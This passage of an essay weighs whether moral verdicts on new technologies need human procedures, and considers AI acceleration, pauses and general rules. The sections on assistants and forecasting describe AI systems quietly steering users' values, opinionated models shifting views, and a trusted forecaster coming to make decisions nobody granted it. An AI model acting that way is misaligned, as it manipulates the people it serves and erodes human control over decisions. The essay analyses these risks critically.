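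One problem for the procedural argument is that real procedures have often left out the people they affected. The Anglican bishops who ruled on contraception in 1930 were all men, and Warnock's committee had sixteen members. Defenders can reply that procedures should be improved rather than abandoned, but that doesn't help people who are excluded now. CEV would at least count everyone alive, so an accurate version might represent those people better than a bad parliament does.

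A more serious objection comes from *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 Supreme Court ruling that let Virginia sterilize Carrie Buck. The state's 1924 law required notice, a hearing and a right of appeal, and Buck received all three. Her lawyer, who had sat on the board of the institution that wanted to sterilize her, called no witnesses. The Court ruled against her eight to one. Justice Holmes wrote that her side was attacking the law itself, not the procedure.

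By Premise 1, part of this was wrong, because the patients had no say in making the law and Buck had no real advocate. But Buck might have lost even with a good lawyer and a vote, since many other states passed similar laws. So the objection still holds. Taking part in a decision does not make every outcome acceptable, and some rights must be protected from any majority.

CEV has the same problem. Yudkowsky accepts that 80% of extrapolated humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, but he refused to write a list of rights into the AI because he thought he would get at least three in ten wrong. His caution is reasonable, but it would leave someone in Carrie Buck's position dependent on the majority's goodwill or on the Last Judge.

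Delay also harms people who need the new option. One member of the British jury, who lived with severe pain, asked a genetic counsellor, "How much more suffering do you need to see" before the law changes? Some options need no collective verdict. A woman who buys a pregnancy test makes a decision about herself, so her own consent is enough. Embryo editing is different because it affects a child and perhaps that child's descendants. Waiting for a verdict on it does real harm, and the procedural argument gives no reason to think that harm is small.

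### How an assistant could hold people to their old values

An AI that is supposed to follow people's verdicts might also influence those verdicts. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models what could happen if everyone had a personal AI assistant that learned its user's values. The model represents values as positions in a space. The values that best fit current conditions drift, and each user tries to follow them, but the assistant's advice pulls the user back towards a running average of what that user has valued.

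The effect is easiest to see with one user, one assistant and a steady drift. The number of time steps by which the user's values lag behind conditions is

(1/*w*) × (1 + *α*/*λ*),

where *w* is how fast the user learns from experience, *α* is the strength of the assistant's pull and *λ* is how fast the assistant updates its picture of the user. In the researchers' standard settings, *w* is 0.05 and both *α* and *λ* are 0.1. The user is then 40 steps behind, compared with 20 if the assistant had no pull. If *α* rises to 0.4, the lag is 100 steps.

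The user may not notice. With these settings, the assistant's picture of her is always ten steps out of date, whether its pull is weak or strong. If she judges it by how well it matches her own values, she has no more reason to distrust a strong pull than a weak one. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. In simulations of 1,000 users, a stronger pull also slowed recovery after a sudden change in conditions. If institutions follow public opinion, they slow down too.

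These results depend heavily on the assumptions. In the model, everyone has an assistant, all the assistants work in the same way, and no one is born or dies. Most importantly, changing conditions always set the right direction for people's values. If a society were drifting towards forced sterilization, anyone who resisted would count as badly adapted, and an assistant that held them to their old values would count as harmful. The researchers acknowledge that their model cannot distinguish good changes from bad ones. A weaker pull from the assistant is always better in the model because the assistant can only pull people away from values that are right by definition.

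One suggested remedy is for the assistant to influence its user less when the user's values lag behind new conditions. But the assistant would first have to know which values suit those conditions, and people often disagree about that.

The problem the model describes applies most directly to AI that follows past preferences. CEV is meant to anticipate moral growth, so it would not necessarily have this fault. But it could give people less practice in changing their minds if it settled each question before they had argued about it, which the model does not cover. In the formula, a lower *w* also lengthens the lag.

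### Informing, forecasting and deciding

An AI could have three roles in reaching a verdict, and the procedural argument is stronger against some than others. It is weak against an AI that informs people. On the British jury, experts went from table to table answering questions, and an AI could answer questions for millions of people. But its answers could also steer them. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who wrote with an opinionated language model shifted their views on policy. People would need other sources and a way to challenge how the AI framed the question.

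Forecasting is also compatible with the three premises, provided that people can reject the forecast. In 1927 the Supreme Court might have learned from an accurate forecast that Virginia would repeal its sterilization law in 1974 and that its governor would apologize in 2002. The judges could still have ruled as they did, but Buck's side would have had a new argument. But the more reliable a forecaster became, the harder it would be to overrule. A minister who went against an AI that had never been wrong would have to explain why, and after a while few ministers might try, which would leave the AI making the decisions even though nobody had given it that power.

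All three premises count against an AI that openly decides for people who could have been asked. The best candidate for an exception is a temporary hold on an irreversible step, because it lets people choose later. But a hold is still a rule, and it most burdens those who need the option now. People should therefore set its length in advance, as Clinton's bioethics commission tried to do with its proposed ban on cloning.

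## Whether the old pace of moral adaptation could cope with superintelligence

Anyone setting the length of a temporary hold on a new option needs to know how long people usually take to reach a verdict. Past cases give only a rough idea, because the length depends on when we start and stop counting. The table counts from an early use or official recognition of each option to a national legal rule or model law that lasted. The last two columns show the effect of choosing a different end point.

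| Case | Start | Lasting rule | Delay | Earlier end point | Later end point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IVF in Britain | 1978, first birth | 1990, Act of Parliament | 12 years | 1984, Warnock report: 6 years | 2001, ban on implanting cloned embryos: 23 years |
| Brain death in the United States | 1968, Harvard criteria | 1981, model Act | 13 years | 1970, Kansas statute: 2 years | 2023, revision abandoned unfinished: at least 55 years |
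| Brain death in Japan | 1968, Wada's heart transplant | 1997, transplant law | 29 years | 1985, ministry's medical criteria: 17 years | 2009, revised law: 41 years |
| The pill in the United States | 1960, FDA approval | 1972, right extended to single people | 12 years | 1965, right of married couples: 5 years | 2024, bill to protect contraception fails: at least 64 years |

The delay for brain death in the United States could be two years or more than 55. The length of a delay also depends on the starting point. Britain took 21 years to regulate IVF if we count from 1969, when Edwards and Steptoe reported fertilizing human eggs in a dish. Japan's 39-year wait for the pill came before women could legally use it for contraception, so a count from first use would miss it. The table also leaves out disputes that never produced a rule, and including them would make institutions look slower.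 For example, the US Congress has still not passed a ban on cloning people, 29 years after Dolly.

Twelve years is a reasonable estimate of how long a country takes to make its first rule on a new technology, if nobody manages to block it. Little of that time has to be spent deliberating. Britain waited four years after Louise Brown's birth to appoint Warnock's committee, which reported in two years, and Parliament took another six to pass the Act. A government in a hurry could cut most of the waiting. But the waiting also produced evidence. By 1990 the oldest IVF child was twelve, and no committee in 1980 could have found out how such children would be doing at that age.

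### Ten times faster

If technology moved ten times faster, twelve years of deliberation would span 120 years of change at the old rate. If a government began considering IVF in 1978 and passed its law in 1990, technology would by then have reached the level otherwise expected in 2098. To keep up, the government would have to finish in about 14 months.

The number of questions is a separate problem. Let *a* be the number of options arriving each year that need a new verdict, and *s* the number that institutions settle. If both rates are constant and *a* is larger, the backlog after *t* years is

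(*a* − *s*) × *t*.

Suppose new technologies raise one moral question a year and institutions settle one a year, so there is no backlog. If ten questions arrive each year and institutions still settle one, the backlog reaches 90 after a decade. Doubling the institutions' capacity would reduce it only to 80.

More committees would reduce the backlog but not the delay. A country that works on twelve questions at once and takes twelve years over each settles an average of one a year. With ten times as many committees it could settle ten a year, but each would still take twelve years. AI could shorten the work by collecting evidence and drafting laws, though the procedural argument would still apply to letting it make the final decision.

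### Whether technology will move that fast

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes the best-known case for a tenfold acceleration. It estimates that human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The research effort of AI systems grows about 25-fold a year, because each year developers can use about 2.5 times as much computing power and get about ten times as much work from each unit of it. This growth hardly affects total research effort while AI does little of the research, but the total would rise sharply once AI contributes as much as human researchers.

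MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow at least 600-fold over that decade, allowing for discoveries becoming harder to make and researchers duplicating one another's work. They raise this to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Even in their conservative scenario, effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers, so they think a century of progress in that decade is more likely than not.

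The allowance for experiments is the weakest step, because extra thinking cannot replace waiting for a result. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), gives the example of osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Tests on rats predict so well which drugs will work that about 84% of final-stage trials succeed. Those trials still enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people and follow them for three to five years, because researchers have to wait for enough of them to break a bone. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, five of them in such a trial. If AI did everything else instantly, development would be only twice as fast.

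Manufacturing could also hold progress back. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots eventually to build factories and more robots, but they concede that people would have to help build the first ones, so the start would be fairly gradual. They answer the general objection that slow fields would hold back overall progress by arguing that these fields do not limit the average. Mathematics, computer science and other fields that can rely on simulation could advance quickly while drug development lagged.

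This reply may be right, but it makes past cases less useful as a guide. Most of those cases involved human bodies, which would slow research down because researchers must wait for patients to recover or children to grow up. New options would arrive fastest in fields without such waits. One of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples is digital beings that might deserve moral consideration.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the effects of AI to take decades. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing a method from building products on it and from people using those products. Factories gained little from electric generators for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until owners redesigned their buildings and how their employees worked. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because companies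 could not safely let an unreliable car learn on busy roads. Narayanan and Kapoor also think societies will refuse to let AI developers experiment freely on people. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that their thesis would hold even if AI began improving itself.

Slow adoption would give institutions time to deal with unemployment, which depends on how many firms use a technology. It would help less with moral judgment, because a single use can raise a moral question. Barnard needed only one donor for the first human heart transplant, and He Jiankui needed only a few couples to create gene-edited babies. Some of the things that Narayanan and Kapoor say slow adoption are regulations, so their forecast partly depends on regulators keeping up.

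Evidence from 2026 shows that AI research is accelerating, but there is less evidence about the rest of science. MacAskill and Moorhouse reported that the length of machine-learning tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026), which covers a range of software tasks, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, though later estimates by others are nearer four months. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, based on ratings made by its own models. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

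AI can speed up work more than it increases the number of finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by 30%, according to MIT Sloan (September 2026).

Forecasts of advanced AI differ by decades. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a roughly 60% chance that an AI would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 (The Decoder, May 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute (June 2026) reported that its median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, if it arrives this century. Part of the gap comes from definitions, because the institute required AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute also said its experts are probably underestimating progress. Neither forecast covers how fast technology as a whole will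 change, so a tenfold acceleration is a possibility to prepare for rather than an established trend.

### The Collingridge dilemma

A faster pace would worsen a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. He wrote, in a passage quoted in Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma*, that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time people see the need, change is slow and expensive because firms have invested in the technology and users depend on it.

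In 1979, for example, a rule against creating spare embryos would have disrupted few patients, because hardly any clinics offered IVF. By 2024, creating them was so routine that the Alabama ruling led the state's clinics to stop work.

Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, tests the dilemma against several decades of experience and finds it less serious than it sounds. Governments have usually coped when a new technology caused harm in familiar ways, such as a new engine that emits a known pollutant, or when engineers could build in several layers of protection, as in aviation. They have done worse when the harm was of a new kind, when it depended on how people chose to use the technology, or when nobody could say exactly what the technology was. Parson puts "designer babies" in the second of these three groups and AI in the third.

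Parson focuses mainly on damage to health and the environment, which nearly everyone agrees is bad once they know about it. Moral verdicts are harder to agree on because people can know all the effects of an option and still disagree, as they did in the Alabama dispute, where everyone knew what happens to a discarded embryo.

### What pauses achieve and what they cost

The simplest response is to delay an option until people have had time to think. In 1974 American biologists called for a pause in some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they feared creating dangerous microbes. The following February, scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed that most of the work could resume under safety precautions matched to the estimated danger. No catastrophe followed, but Parson notes that this may show good judgment or just luck, since nobody could calculate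 the risk beforehand.

That pause was easy to enforce, because the researchers were few, knew one another and depended largely on public money. The American moratorium on funding IVF research worked much less well, because it did not apply in England, where the first IVF baby was born. The pause in heart transplants after 1968 protected patients, but if the four centres that carried on had stopped too, surgeons would have learned much less about rejection.

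Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model when waiting is worthwhile. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch to a faster-growing technology that may turn out to be harmful, and some sectors that switch will be unable to go back. A sector should switch once the yearly gain exceeds

*μ* × *λ* × *η* × (the loss from being stuck),

where *μ* is the current probability that the technology is harmful, *λ* is the yearly rate at which the harm would appear if it is coming, and *η* is the chance of being unable to go back.

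Suppose these are 20%, 10% and 50%. The yearly gain must exceed 1% of the loss, or only 0.2% if the chance of being stuck is 10%. Ten years without any harm would also lower the required gain, because *μ* would fall from 20% to about 8%. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that when the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's power, faster growth can be a reason to adopt it more slowly.

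These results depend on the assumption that people learn about a technology's danger equally fast however few of them use it. This makes waiting look better than it often is, because people also learn through use, as transplant surgeons did by operating. The model also measures total output, which a short delay reduces only slightly when the benefits continue forever. But a patient with a failing heart can die during a short delay, and Japan's delay lasted three decades.

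### Trials, rankings and general rules

Collingridge preferred decisions that people could easily correct. According to Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), he favoured small steps, several competing technologies, and many small installations over a few large ones, even if this was less efficient. Britain introduced mitochondrial donation in roughly this way, with the regulator approving each case. Parliament can end the programme at any time but cannot undo the birth of a child, so a trial that a society can reverse can still be irreversible for the people in it. Genus and Stirling add that Collingridge never explained how to decide who counts as affected, which is often the question in dispute.

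Some trials could start sooner without becoming harder to stop. Teslo recommends Australia's system, in which an ethics committee approves most early drug trials. The regulator only has to be notified of these trials, but it can still halt them. Industry leaders told her that Australian sites can start giving patients drugs about twice as quickly as American ones.

With 90 questions waiting, a government would also have to decide which options to hold back. Acemoglu and Lensman's formula supports holding back the hardest to reverse first. A home pregnancy test would go straight on sale, while heritable changes to an embryo would wait, as the professional societies behind the germline moratorium want. But people may not know early on how reversible a technology is. Digital beings could be especially easy to misjudge, because a company could switch one off in a second, but doing so might be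 a serious wrong if the being has moral claims.

General rules would reduce the number of questions. The Asilomar conference sorted experiments into classes of danger and set precautions for each class, rather than judging experiments one at a time. Such rules last longer when they are based on the reason for a restriction instead of the method in use at the time. Britain's 1990 Act was written around fertilization, so it did not fit cloning or embryo models. The rule of insurable interest is based on the reason for the restriction, so American states could extend it to investment trusts that did not exist in 1774.

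If ten new options appeared each year and general rules covered eight of them, only two would need separate judgments. Institutions that settled one question a year would then have a backlog of ten after a decade, instead of the 90 they would have without the rules. Institutions that settled two a year would have no backlog.
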